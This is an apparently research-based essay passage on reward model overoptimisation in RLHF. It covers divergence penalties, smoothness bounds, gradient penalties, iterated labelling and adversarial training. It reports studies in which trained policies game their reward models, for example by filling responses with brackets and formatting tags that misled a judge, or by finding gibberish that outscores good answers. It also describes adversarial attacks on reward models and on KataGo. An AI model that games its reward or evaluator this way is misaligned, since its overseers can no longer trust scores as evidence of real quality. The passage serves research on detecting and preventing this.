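Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is the objective with the chi-squared penalty. A policy that maximises this objective therefore maximises a guaranteed minimum for its true utility, which is a form of pessimism. With the best choice of τ, its regret relative to any comparison policy π* is at most 2ε√M(π*). If ε is 0.01 and M(π*) is 100, the regret is at most 0.2.

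Unlike the guarantee in the previous section, this limit doesn't depend on the coverage of the policy that optimisation produced. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* shows that no method can guarantee a regret below a quarter of ε√M(π*), so the chi-squared penalty's guarantee is within a factor of eight of the best possible.

Huang and colleagues build the penalty into direct preference optimisation, a common direct alignment method. The original method in effect scores a response by the logarithm of the ratio z = π(y)/π_ref(y). Their version uses z + log z, which requires changing one line of code. The number of comparisons it needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it has to match, whereas ordinary methods may need data that cover every candidate policy.

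The theorem assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the network can represent the best penalised policy. The data required grows exponentially with the range of true rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that such a guarantee is impossible for general preferences that don't follow this kind of formula.

The same penalty can also work without training. In best-of-n, a larger n makes a good response more likely to appear but also exposes more of the reward model's errors. The regret bound in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* therefore has one term that shrinks like M(π*)/n and another that grows like ε√n. Even with the ideal n, the bound scales with ε^(2/3) instead of ε. Ignoring constants, an error of ε = 0.001 then allows regret of about 0.01.

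The paper's alternative method draws a large number of responses and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then draws a fresh set and accepts each response with a probability proportional to max(0, U − λ). More samples bring the result closer to the ideal penalised policy without increasing the optimisation pressure. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the new method's accuracy did not decline. Engineers still have to choose τ, and the best value depends on quantities they usually don't know.

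The chi-squared penalty also fails to protect against some errors if it is weak enough. In Gans's example, the worst output, C, becomes as likely as the best one when τ falls to about 0.006 under a KL penalty and about 0.0008 under a chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared penalty also treats a rare good output exactly like an equally rare bad one with the same score, because its effect depends only on the probabilities and the proxy.

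### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) defines a proxy U as hackable if some policy that maximises expected U has a lower expected V than the reference policy. U can be hackable even if it correlates well with V on the reference policy's outputs. In Gans's example this correlation is 0.88, yet fully optimising U leads to the worst output.

They also show that a KL penalty on individual actions can be ineffective. Small changes in a driver's steering, for instance, can add up to a completely different route. They propose penalising changes in how often a policy reaches each state instead. Kwa and colleagues add that KL divergence is still weak against heavy tails when the penalty applies to states.

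Correlation becomes more useful in combination with the chi-squared divergence. Let r be the correlation between U and V on reference outputs, and let g_U and g_V be the changes in their averages, each measured in its own standard deviations. U then consists of a part proportional to V and an uncorrelated remainder, and the divergence limits how far the average of the remainder can rise. This gives

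g_V ≥ [g_U − √(1 − r²) · √(M(π) − 1)] / r

for any positive r. The table applies this limit to best-of-n in Gans's example.

| n | Minimum expected V guaranteed by the formula | Actual expected V |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The guarantee follows the actual decline closely, although the formula contains no information about which output is bad. To use the guarantee, an engineer would need to estimate r and the spread of V from true ratings of a sample of reference outputs. A small mistake in r matters a great deal when M(π) is large, because going from r = 0.99 to r = 0.98 raises the factor √(1 − r²) from 0.14 to 0.20.

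### Selective penalties

A penalty on every output also suppresses improvements that the proxy scores correctly. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains an image generator with a KL penalty on only about 10% of its images. It penalises the images that the proxy ranks much higher within a batch than two other reward models do, on the theory that these scores are the least trustworthy. It also periodically resets the reference policy to the current one and gives extra reward to good images that differ from the rest.

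In one task the reward was the legibility of requested text, and in the other it was the score on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the right objects in the right arrangement. HPSv3, a separate model of human preferences, gives some indication of overall quality.

| Training | Text score | HPSv3 after text training | GenEval score | HPSv3 after GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
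| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective penalty (GARDO) | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective penalty achieved nearly all of the proxy gain and avoided most of the damage. On GenEval, however, HPSv3 still ended below its starting value, and it ended higher with the ordinary penalty. The comparison also changes several things at once. The selective penalty was four times as strong on the images it affected, and without the reward for variety, HPSv3 fell to 8.61 after GenEval training.

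He and colleagues report other quality measures, but two of these come from the same reward models that selected images for the penalty, so those two are weaker evidence than HPSv3. Resetting the reference policy also removes any fixed limit on how far the generator can move from its original outputs. When the researchers extended the text training from 600 to 1,400 steps, the text score rose from 0.92 to 0.96 and HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

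## How smoothness limits the error between data points

The KL and chi-squared penalties depend on how likely the reference policy was to produce an output, not on its content. But an output that closely resembles one people have already judged probably has a similar value. If V and U are both smooth, this resemblance limits the error on outputs nobody has judged.

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance moved. Suppose V has constant L_V, U has constant L_U, and the error is at most ε at every data point. Take any option x whose nearest data point, x₀, is a distance r away. Then

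|U(x) − V(x)| ≤ |U(x) − U(x₀)| + |U(x₀) − V(x₀)| + |V(x₀) − V(x)| ≤ ε + (L_U + L_V) · r

This bound holds for every option within r of the data, not just on average. A search limited to those options therefore has a regret of at most twice the bound, relative to the best of them. If both constants are 1, ε is 0.01 and r is 0.1, the error is at most 0.21 and the regret at most 0.42.

The bound weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose each option is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and divide each axis into ten intervals. With one number there are ten cells, and a data point in the middle of each leaves no option more than 0.05 away. With ten numbers there are ten billion cells, and even with a data point in the middle of every cell, the corners would be 0.16 away and the error there could reach 0.33. With only 50 random data points for these ten-number options, a typical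 option is about 0.7 from the nearest one, so the bound is about 1.4, which is useless if all values lie between 0 and 1. Halving the distances in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as many data points.

Real data usually vary in fewer ways than their format allows. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, cite estimates that MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, has an effective dimension slightly above 10, and that the ImageNet photographs have one of about 40. Halving the distances between data points in 40 dimensions would still take about a trillion times as much data. These estimates also apply only to natural images, and a search over pixels can produce images that aren't natural.

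### Sampling and climbing

The bound is the same for every search method, but a search that follows the slope of U may do worse than one that samples at random and keeps the highest scores. For example, a rocket designer could generate designs and show them to a person until one passes, or could build a model of the person's approval into the search. The second method might find designs that win approval without being any good.

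In 2019 two researchers compared sampling with gradient ascent in a small simulation. Gradient ascent usually reaches higher proxy scores and could do more harm for that reason alone, so they compared options with equal proxy scores.

1. For V they used a neural network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of ten units. They first trained it on 1,023 random points, because an untrained network was so smooth that a proxy could copy it easily.
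2. They trained a proxy U with the same architecture on the values of V at 50 random points.
3. They drew a million random inputs, then moved each one 50 gradient steps uphill on U.
4. They grouped the original and the moved inputs into narrow bands of proxy score and compared the average V in each band.

Over ten repetitions, the moved inputs had a lower V than random inputs with the same score. When the proxy was instead trained to match the gradient of V at the sampled points rather than its value, the moved inputs had the higher V.

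A one-dimensional example shows how the first result can arise. Let V(x) = x for x between 0 and 1, and let the error be a fine ripple, 0.1 · sin(50x). The ripple is small enough that V accounts for 94% of the variation in U, so choosing the highest-scoring of many random points works well. But the ripple's slope reaches 5, while the slope of V is only 1, so gradient ascent stops at the top of the nearest ripple. Ignoring the edges, this raises U by 0.106 on average and V by only 0.008. Steep errors can mislead gradient ascent even when they are too small to affect sampling much, and training on 50 values does little to control the steepness between them.

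Matching gradients removes much of the error that changes steeply, but it can still leave U too high or too low across whole regions, because small errors in slope add up over long distances. The reversal probably occurs because random sampling then tends to select points where U is too high, while part of the score gained by ascent comes from slopes that are nearly right.

Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, relate the quality of an optimised design to how well the gradients of the learned function match the true ones. A simple calculation shows why the number of steps matters. Start two ascents from the same point, one on U and one on V, with step size η. If the gradients differ by at most g everywhere and the gradient of V changes by at most β per unit of distance, then after m steps the two ascents are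 at most

(g/β) · ((1 + ηβ)^m − 1)

apart. With β = 1 and the simulation's 50 steps of size 0.1, this is about 116 times g. After 100 steps it is almost 14,000 times g. This is a worst case, and the paths stay much closer together if V has a single smooth peak.

The simulation could calculate the gradient exactly, but people can't report the gradient of their values. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes how to estimate the mismatch in gradients from pairs of designs and their measured values. However, a pair gives only the total change between two designs, not the slope at each point between them, so the designs have to be close together for this method to control a fine ripple.

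Several commenters on the simulation doubted that random functions are a good model of Goodhart's law. They thought the usual failure comes from trade-offs like those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example, and random functions don't have that structure. Trade-offs also appear only once a system is using its resources fairly well, because until then it can improve the measure without giving anything up. One commenter had simulated causal networks instead and found them little better as a model, since people choose measures with some understanding of what causes what.

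Another commenter pointed out that comparing options with equal scores doesn't settle which search to use. If the slopes of V and of the error are unrelated, climbing U still tends to raise V, so the best options it finds may be better than the best random ones. In the ripple example, V rises a little on average. The simulation is good evidence that climbing exploits errors in slope, but it doesn't estimate how large those errors are in a real reward model.

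### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a direct failure of smoothness. Someone changes an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier's score changes completely. V stays the same, so the whole change in the score is error.

Such changes are possible because many tiny effects add up. Suppose an image consists of 200,000 numbers, and the score rises or falls by 0.01 per unit change in any one of them. Moving every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 200,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 20. If the directions are random instead, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.04. Testing a network with random noise is therefore a poor way to learn what a directed search can do to it.

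As described earlier, unconstrained gradient ascent on a classifier's cat score usually produces noise rather than a picture of a cat. Some people had hoped that only an adversary would find such inputs, and that the image scored as most like a cat would look like one. The best future according to a learned value model might then also be good. Searches that don't use the gradient can find these inputs too. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports that an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters images and keeps the high scorers, found unrecognisable images that a network identified as familiar objects with at least 99.6% confidence. Retraining a digit classifier on such images didn't help for long, because the search kept finding new ones.

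The same happens with text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that optimised nonsense outscored good reference answers on a top-ranked reward model, while random nonsense scored poorly.

A search can therefore find these inputs without hostile intent, provided it optimises hard enough and can reach them. Best-of-n sampling from a language model can reach few of them, because nearly all the samples are ordinary text.

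The image that a classifier scores highest as a cat looks much better if the classifier is smoother. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019) used a classifier trained to resist small changes designed to fool it. They could generate and edit recognisable images just by adjusting the image in gradient steps to maximise the classifier's class scores. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes how this procedure adds meaningful features with a robust classifier but makes meaningless, imperceptible changes with an ordinary one. This supports the idea that steep errors cause much of the trouble. But a picture can show a recognisable cat without showing an especially good one, and the option a value model scores highest has to be more than recognisable.

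### The network size that smooth fitting requires

A network that fits its training data exactly may have to be steep if it is too small. Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower limit on the steepness. Let n be the number of training examples, d their dimension and p the number of parameters. Labels contain noise with standard deviation s, and the network fits them with a mean squared error that is lower than the noise variance s² by a margin m. Then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

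L_U ≥ (m/s) · √(nd/p)

A network with about n parameters can fit the data, but only with a slope of order √d. Fitting the data with a moderate slope takes about nd parameters.

The main idea of the proof is easiest to see when each label is randomly +1 or −1. In many dimensions, a smooth function is close to its average at almost every input, so it can rarely be near +1 at half the data points and near −1 at the other half. The probability that a given function with constant L fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the limit above.

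The theorem requires the data to come from a distribution on which smooth functions concentrate in this way, such as points on a high-dimensional sphere, or from a mixture of such distributions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes this condition and extends the theorem to outputs with several components and to examples that depend on one another.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with published experiments on MNIST, while calling the comparison highly speculative. For 60,000 images and an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law requires one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, networks began to resist small hostile changes to the images at about 200,000 parameters and were still improving at 3 million. For ImageNet, the law suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the robustly trained networks of 2021 had.

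Reward models may already be large enough to be smooth. With the 90,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues used, a reward model with 8 billion parameters has more than nd if the effective dimension of the text is below about 89,000. If the law carries over to comparisons, such a model doesn't have to be steep. Training may still fail to make it smooth, and the high scores for nonsense suggest that this happens often.

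The law also applies only to networks that fit the noise in their labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that engineers could avoid its conclusion by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. This matters for human comparisons because people often disagree, so a network that reproduces every choice has memorised some noise.

Fitting noise also cancels the benefit of more data in the Lipschitz bound, so more data tighten the bound only if training averages out the noise. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove that any function that fits n noisy labels in d dimensions has a slope of order n^(1/d) or more, however many parameters it has. As points fill a bounded region, some neighbours come within a distance of order n^(−1/d), and noise gives some of them different labels. With ten billion points in ten dimensions, distances to the data shrink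 tenfold and the required slope grows tenfold, so L_U · r stays about the same.

Even a smooth function that fits the data perfectly may be uninformative between the data points. To show that their law is close to the best possible, Bubeck and Sellke construct a function that equals the label at each data point, falls steadily to zero within a distance of one, and is zero everywhere else. It has a moderate Lipschitz constant and no error on the data. An agent that maximised it would choose one of the training examples with the highest label, which is safe but gains nothing from searching beyond those examples.

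### Penalising steep rewards

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reverses this reasoning. If V is smooth, U must be wrong wherever it is very steep, so training should avoid policies that depend on steep rewards.

Suppose V has Lipschitz constant L. Call two responses a sharp pair if they are within a distance δ of each other but their proxy scores differ by more than K, where K is greater than Lδ. Their true values differ by at most Lδ, so U must exaggerate the difference. Write B(z) for the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring a response with a lead of z, and q for the chance that two responses drawn from the policy form a sharp pair. Then

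loss of U − loss of V ≥ 2 · (B(K) − B(Lδ))² · q

where the loss is the average negative log probability that each function assigns to people's choices between the policy's responses. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.2 and q = 0.1, U's loss is at least 0.022 higher. That is little compared with the 0.693 of random guessing, so even a fairly large share of sharp pairs guarantees only a small error. The inequality also works in one direction only, because a policy without sharp pairs can still have a very inaccurate U.

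Nobody can count sharp pairs directly without a distance between texts, so the researchers instead subtract a penalty from expected U. The penalty is proportional to the squared length of the gradient of expected U with respect to the policy's weights. This gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, so the penalty works mainly by discouraging the steep climb towards a narrow one. Their proof links flatness in the weights to flatness among the responses by assuming that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy adds normally distributed noise to an average response. Language models meet neither condition, so the argument depends mostly on the experiments.

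The penalty takes little compute. A program moves the weights slightly along the gradient, calculates the gradient again and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one mathematics experiment, this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the idea indirectly, on summaries scored by a gold reward model. They periodically reset the reference policy, as in GARDO, and kept training after the reward had stopped rising. In a run with a 1-billion-parameter model, the gradient, the sharpness of the peak and the reward model's error all fell towards the end of each period. The share of summaries that the gold model scored above the human-written references rose from 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty to 78.1% with resets. Two other models gained 8 and 16 percentage points, but the fourth,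 already at 82.5% without resets, did not improve. Weakening the KL penalty did not have the same effect.

They then used the gradient penalty itself, without a KL penalty, on general instructions and on GSM8K. For the instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the training preferences and later judged the results. For GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model marked the answers during training, and the researchers separately checked the answers against the correct solutions. The table gives percentages.

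| Penalty | Instructions won, 0.5B model | Instructions won, 1.5B | Instructions won, 3B | GSM8K correct, 0.5B | GSM8K correct, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The GSM8K results are the stronger evidence, because whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on another model's judgement. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to almost zero. In the runs with the smaller policy, which the researchers examined more closely, responses filled up with brackets and formatting tags that misled the judge, even though it had been given the correct answer. The length of the gradient rose as this began, so it might also serve as a warning.

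Gradient penalties also helped, though less, when a program checked the answers. On MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy on the most difficult fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000 without a penalty, but rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with one. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from more stable training, unrelated to any fault in the reward. All the models were small. Resets did slightly better than the gradient penalty for the most accurate of the three reward models used with the instructions.

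Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour regions where U is flat but wrong. There, the penalty could encourage the failure it is meant to prevent, and a small gradient would not mean that U was accurate. They didn't observe this and know of no reward with that property. However, Robometer may be an example, since it scored attempts that opened the wrong drawer about as highly as successes. Small variations in the arm's movement would probably not have changed those scores, in which case a smoothness penalty would not discourage the error.

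### Smooth models of designs

Engineers face the same problem when they learn U from a fixed set of past measurements and use gradient ascent to design a protein, material or robot. *RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) smooths U in two stages. During training, it adds random noise to the designs and trains U to stay accurate when its weights change slightly in the direction that most increases its error. During the search, it adjusts the weights before each step so that U is less steep at the current design but predicts nearly the same score.

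The first stage smooths U only near the training data, but the search soon moves elsewhere. The second stage addresses this weakness, though it adds no new information about V in the regions the search moves to.

RoMA was tested on six problems from the Design-Bench benchmark, with each method proposing 128 designs per problem. On a scale where 0 is the worst design in the data and 1 is the best, RoMA's best designs averaged 1.705, compared with 1.237 for plain gradient ascent and 1.687 for the best earlier method. Its lead over the best earlier method was wider for median designs, where RoMA averaged 1.103, compared with 0.862 for plain ascent and 0.960 for the best earlier method. On the protein problem, plain ascent's best design was worse than the best one already in the data.

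RoMA had the highest average score for its best design on only three of the six problems, and plain ascent did about as well on a problem about the shape of a four-legged robot. The evaluations used simulators or neural networks trained with more data. A neural network standing in for V may be smoother than V itself, which would favour a method that assumes smoothness. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that real designs may behave unexpectedly.

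*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) gives a different reason to prefer flat models. If some small change to the weights of U would turn it into V exactly, and no change of that size alters U's predictions much, then those predictions must already be close to V. The argument is sound, but the assumption that such a small change exists is strong even for a protein, and nobody knows how to check it for human values.

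### Whether human values are smooth

Some things people care about change gradually, such as the temperature of a room or the length of a wait, but others have thresholds. An operation with the patient's consent and the same operation without it may be physically almost identical, yet differ greatly in value. Even gradual values can become very steep near an extreme. In the household budget, where V is a weighted sum of logarithms, the slope for a good with weight 0.5 is 1 when the good gets half the budget and 50 when it gets a hundredth, and it grows without bound as the share approaches zero. V is therefore not Lipschitz near zero, where leaving a good out becomes disastrous.

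The answer also depends on how one measures distance. If distance is the number of characters changed, V is extremely steep for text, since "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character and the second dose might kill someone. Two paraphrases can differ in nearly every word and be equally good. A distance based on meaning would place the two doses far apart and the paraphrases close together.

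Changing the definition of distance doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the distance between two options were the difference in their true values, V would be Lipschitz with constant 1, whatever people valued. But U would have no finite Lipschitz constant if it gave different scores to any two equally good options, because the distance between them would be zero. Calculating this distance would also require already knowing V.

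Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between responses using the numbers with which a language model represents them. Engineers can calculate this distance, and it probably reflects meaning better than a count of characters. But the model's representations may not match a person's judgement of which situations are similar. If a safe and a dangerous answer have nearly the same representation, a smooth U based on that representation has to score them almost equally. Ackermann and colleagues concede that correctness in mathematics may not be smooth under any reasonable distance, because only one final answer earns the reward.

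Paraphrases can test smoothness without a full measure of distance between texts. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) edited the prompts and responses of a standard test for reward models in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as rewording them, adding typing errors or wrapping both responses in quotation marks. All the leading reward models they tried became less accurate. In the mathematics questions, the correct responses always gave the final answer in one format and the wrong ones in another, and swapping the formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

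Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. The table compares its accuracy (%) with that of a model trained in the usual way.

| Type of test | Usual model, original | Usual model, edited | Smoothed model, original | Smoothed model, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
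| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Training on paraphrases also helped with other kinds of edits, and outputs chosen with the smoothed model won up to 59% of comparisons against those chosen with the usual one. But smoothing reduced accuracy on the original tests by 2 to 6 points. In safety, the smoothed model was less accurate than the usual one even on the edited versions, although the edits reduced its accuracy by less. One possible reason is that a few words often decide whether an answer is safe, and training a model to score paraphrases alike may also make it less sensitive to some changes in wording that matter.

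## Collecting new labels where the optimiser goes

Smoothing a reward model adds no information about V, but new labels do. Engineers can collect them where they matter most by repeating four steps:

1. Optimise a policy against the current U.
2. Ask people to label a sample of the policy's outputs.
3. Retrain U on the old and new labels together.
4. Start again with the new U.

In an earlier example, U scored a worthless response just above the best one, and that response made up 0.01% of the data. Someone labelling random responses from the data would need to label about 10,000, on average, to find it. The optimised policy gives that response every time, so the first label on its output exposes the error.

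More generally, the earlier three-part split shows that regret is at most how much U underrates the best policy plus how much it overrates the chosen one. Labelling the chosen policy's outputs reveals any overrating. If those labels agree with the scores, regret can't be much more than how much U underrates the best policy. The new labels also improve coverage, because a policy that supplied half the training data has a coverage ratio of at most 2.

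The loop does less to correct underrated responses, because the policy seldom produces them for people to label. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that the usual procedure relies on the policy's randomness to find anything new.

The number of rounds depends on how well U generalises from each correction. If U overrates a hundred unrelated responses and each round corrects one of them, the loop needs a hundred rounds. A few rounds may be enough if a single label lowers U's scores for a whole style of bad response.

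### From Pong to language models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this loop to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward model learned from all the choices so far, while the agent kept training against the latest version of the reward model.

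The researchers also tried collecting every label at the start. A program supplied the labels, always choosing the clip with the higher true score. In Pong, the agent trained on these early labels sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The labels contained no mistakes, so the failure came from labelling only clips of early behaviour.

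Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how the benefit changes over four rounds with language models. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

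In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at larger distances, as long as each round started from the original policy. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained after four.

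Pooling the labels from every round worked best. This gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra data. But a reward model trained only on the latest round's labels also did much better than the first with the same amount of data, so it also matters where the labels come from.

Shorter rounds may save many labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates small updates to the reward model and the policy. With fewer than 20,000 labels, its method matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. A simulator provided the labels, so the saving could differ with human labellers. Earlier methods of this kind improved at first and then collapsed.

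A reward model doesn't always learn what the new labels were meant to teach it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports experiments on counselling and creative writing in which researchers retrained a reward model on the bad habits that a policy had developed. The policy still exploited the retrained model, whose accuracy on ordinary test comparisons had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. Adding an explicit penalty for each habit as it appeared allowed longer training and produced better responses.

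### Adversarial training

In the loop so far, the policy discovers errors by exploiting them. Adversarial training gives the search for errors to a separate process. Aleksander Madry and colleagues stated the problem for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains. For an image x with label y, they choose the network's weights θ to achieve

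min over θ of the average of [ max over changes δ of size at most r of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation finds the small change to the image that most increases the classifier's loss. It takes gradient steps and, after each one, moves the image back within the permitted distance r. The outer minimisation trains the network to answer correctly despite that change.

For handwritten digits, the trained classifier remained accurate until the permitted changes were large enough to alter which digit a person would see. The search then made changes such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 7 or a 4.

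The altered images don't need new labels, because a small enough change leaves the correct label the same. This doesn't hold for human values, since changing one character in a dose can make good advice deadly. A comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* adds that designers would have to decide which changes an attacker may make, and that a powerful optimiser might be able to change almost anything.

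*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) avoided human labelling by using disagreement between the reward model under attack, U₁, and a second reward model, U₂.

1. They trained a language model to write responses with a high value of U₁ − λU₂, where λ was between 8 and 12. A response also had to beat the average U₁ score of ordinary responses to the same prompt.
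2. They kept responses for which U₁ − λU₂ was at least 1.96 standard deviations above its usual value.
3. They paired each one with an ordinary response that had an above-average U₁ score, and labelled the ordinary response as better.
4. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch.

The labels in the third step are guesses, so the researchers used a gold model to test whether extreme disagreement is a sign of poor quality. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary responses (−0.05) but a correlation of −0.70 among the attacker's responses, which supports the idea.

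They also attacked three leading reward models and asked people and two language models to judge the results. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge found that the reward model had scored the worse response higher.

| Reward model attacked | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B | 79 | 76 | 82 |

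Each reward model had its own weakness. Skywork gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to responses without punctuation.

In the experiments with human comparisons, a policy trained against the improved reward model kept its gains for two to three times as many steps as usual. In a separate test with a gold model, the policy's best score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that the score started to fall later. Using many more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too alike. The procedure took 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

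*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that policies trained against such reward models stayed closer to the reference policy and produced responses that language-model judges preferred.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search misses any bad response that both reward models overrate. They stopped after two rounds because their attack no longer worked. But an attack can fail because it gets stuck, even if the reward model still has serious errors.

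### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides a hard test of such defences. A Go program's learned estimate of who is winning serves as U, and the exact result of each finished game serves as V. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, trains by playing against itself, so it repeats the loop of optimising, observing true results and retraining on an enormous scale, and its games supply perfect labels automatically.

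Even so, in 2023 researchers trained an adversary that beat a strong version of KataGo in 97% of games. The adversary plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. It wins because KataGo overestimates the safety of its own stones when they form a ring, and then loses them all.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already built the first by adding hand-written ring positions to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the adversary. For the third, they trained a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the original type caused the weakness.

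They then trained new adversaries against the defended programs. The table shows how often these adversaries won and how many search steps the defended program used per move. KataGo needs about 64 steps per move to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | Search steps per move | New adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91 |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56 |
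| Nine rounds, adversary trained from the previous one | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

The defences worked well against known attacks. After nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of its games against the adversaries it had trained on. But every new adversary in the table except the first won with another version of the ring. People find these versions similar and equally easy to defend against, so the program evidently hadn't learned the general rule from its many examples.

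The nine rounds made attacks harder when the program searched deeply, as the 4% shows. Yet the separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much computing power as the program it attacked. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, which limited how many different attacks the program saw.

A reward model that resists every known attack may likewise fail against a new one, so engineers should test it with an attacker trained after the defence is finished. The poor generalisation in Go is also a warning for value learning, because wrong labels can't explain it, and human labels would add further errors.

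In other ways Go is a harsher test. KataGo's opponent deliberately steers the game into positions that self-play rarely reaches. The main threat to a reward model may instead be the policy that engineers are training, and they can stop training it early. Misjudging a single group can also lose a game of Go, while an overrated answer may be only slightly worse than the best one.

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed in 2018 about how far adversarial training could go, in an exchange that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep strange errors that a powerful search could find, however much computing power engineers could realistically add. Christiano thought that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data.

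The essay cites later image experiments as a sign that Christiano may be right. The Go results support Yudkowsky at the scale tested, although Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might still fully protect a Go program.

### Cost and irreversible errors

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Each label took a few seconds because the clips were short, but an expert might need hours to judge a research plan.

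One way to reduce labelling costs is to ask people only about difficult cases. *AERO* (2026) sends a pair of responses to the expensive labeller when several reward models disagree about it, and lets the models label the rest. The models' labels help train the policy but never the reward models, which could otherwise reinforce their own mistakes.

Labelling can also be too slow. According to *CoRe* (2026), a video generator can learn to exploit a fixed reward model within a few hundred updates, before engineers could finish a round of relabelling. *CoRe* instead keeps refitting the reward model on the generator's latest videos. *Cooper* (2025) also updates the reward model during training, and uses automatic rules to identify correct answers. This avoids the delay, but only for tasks where such rules exist.

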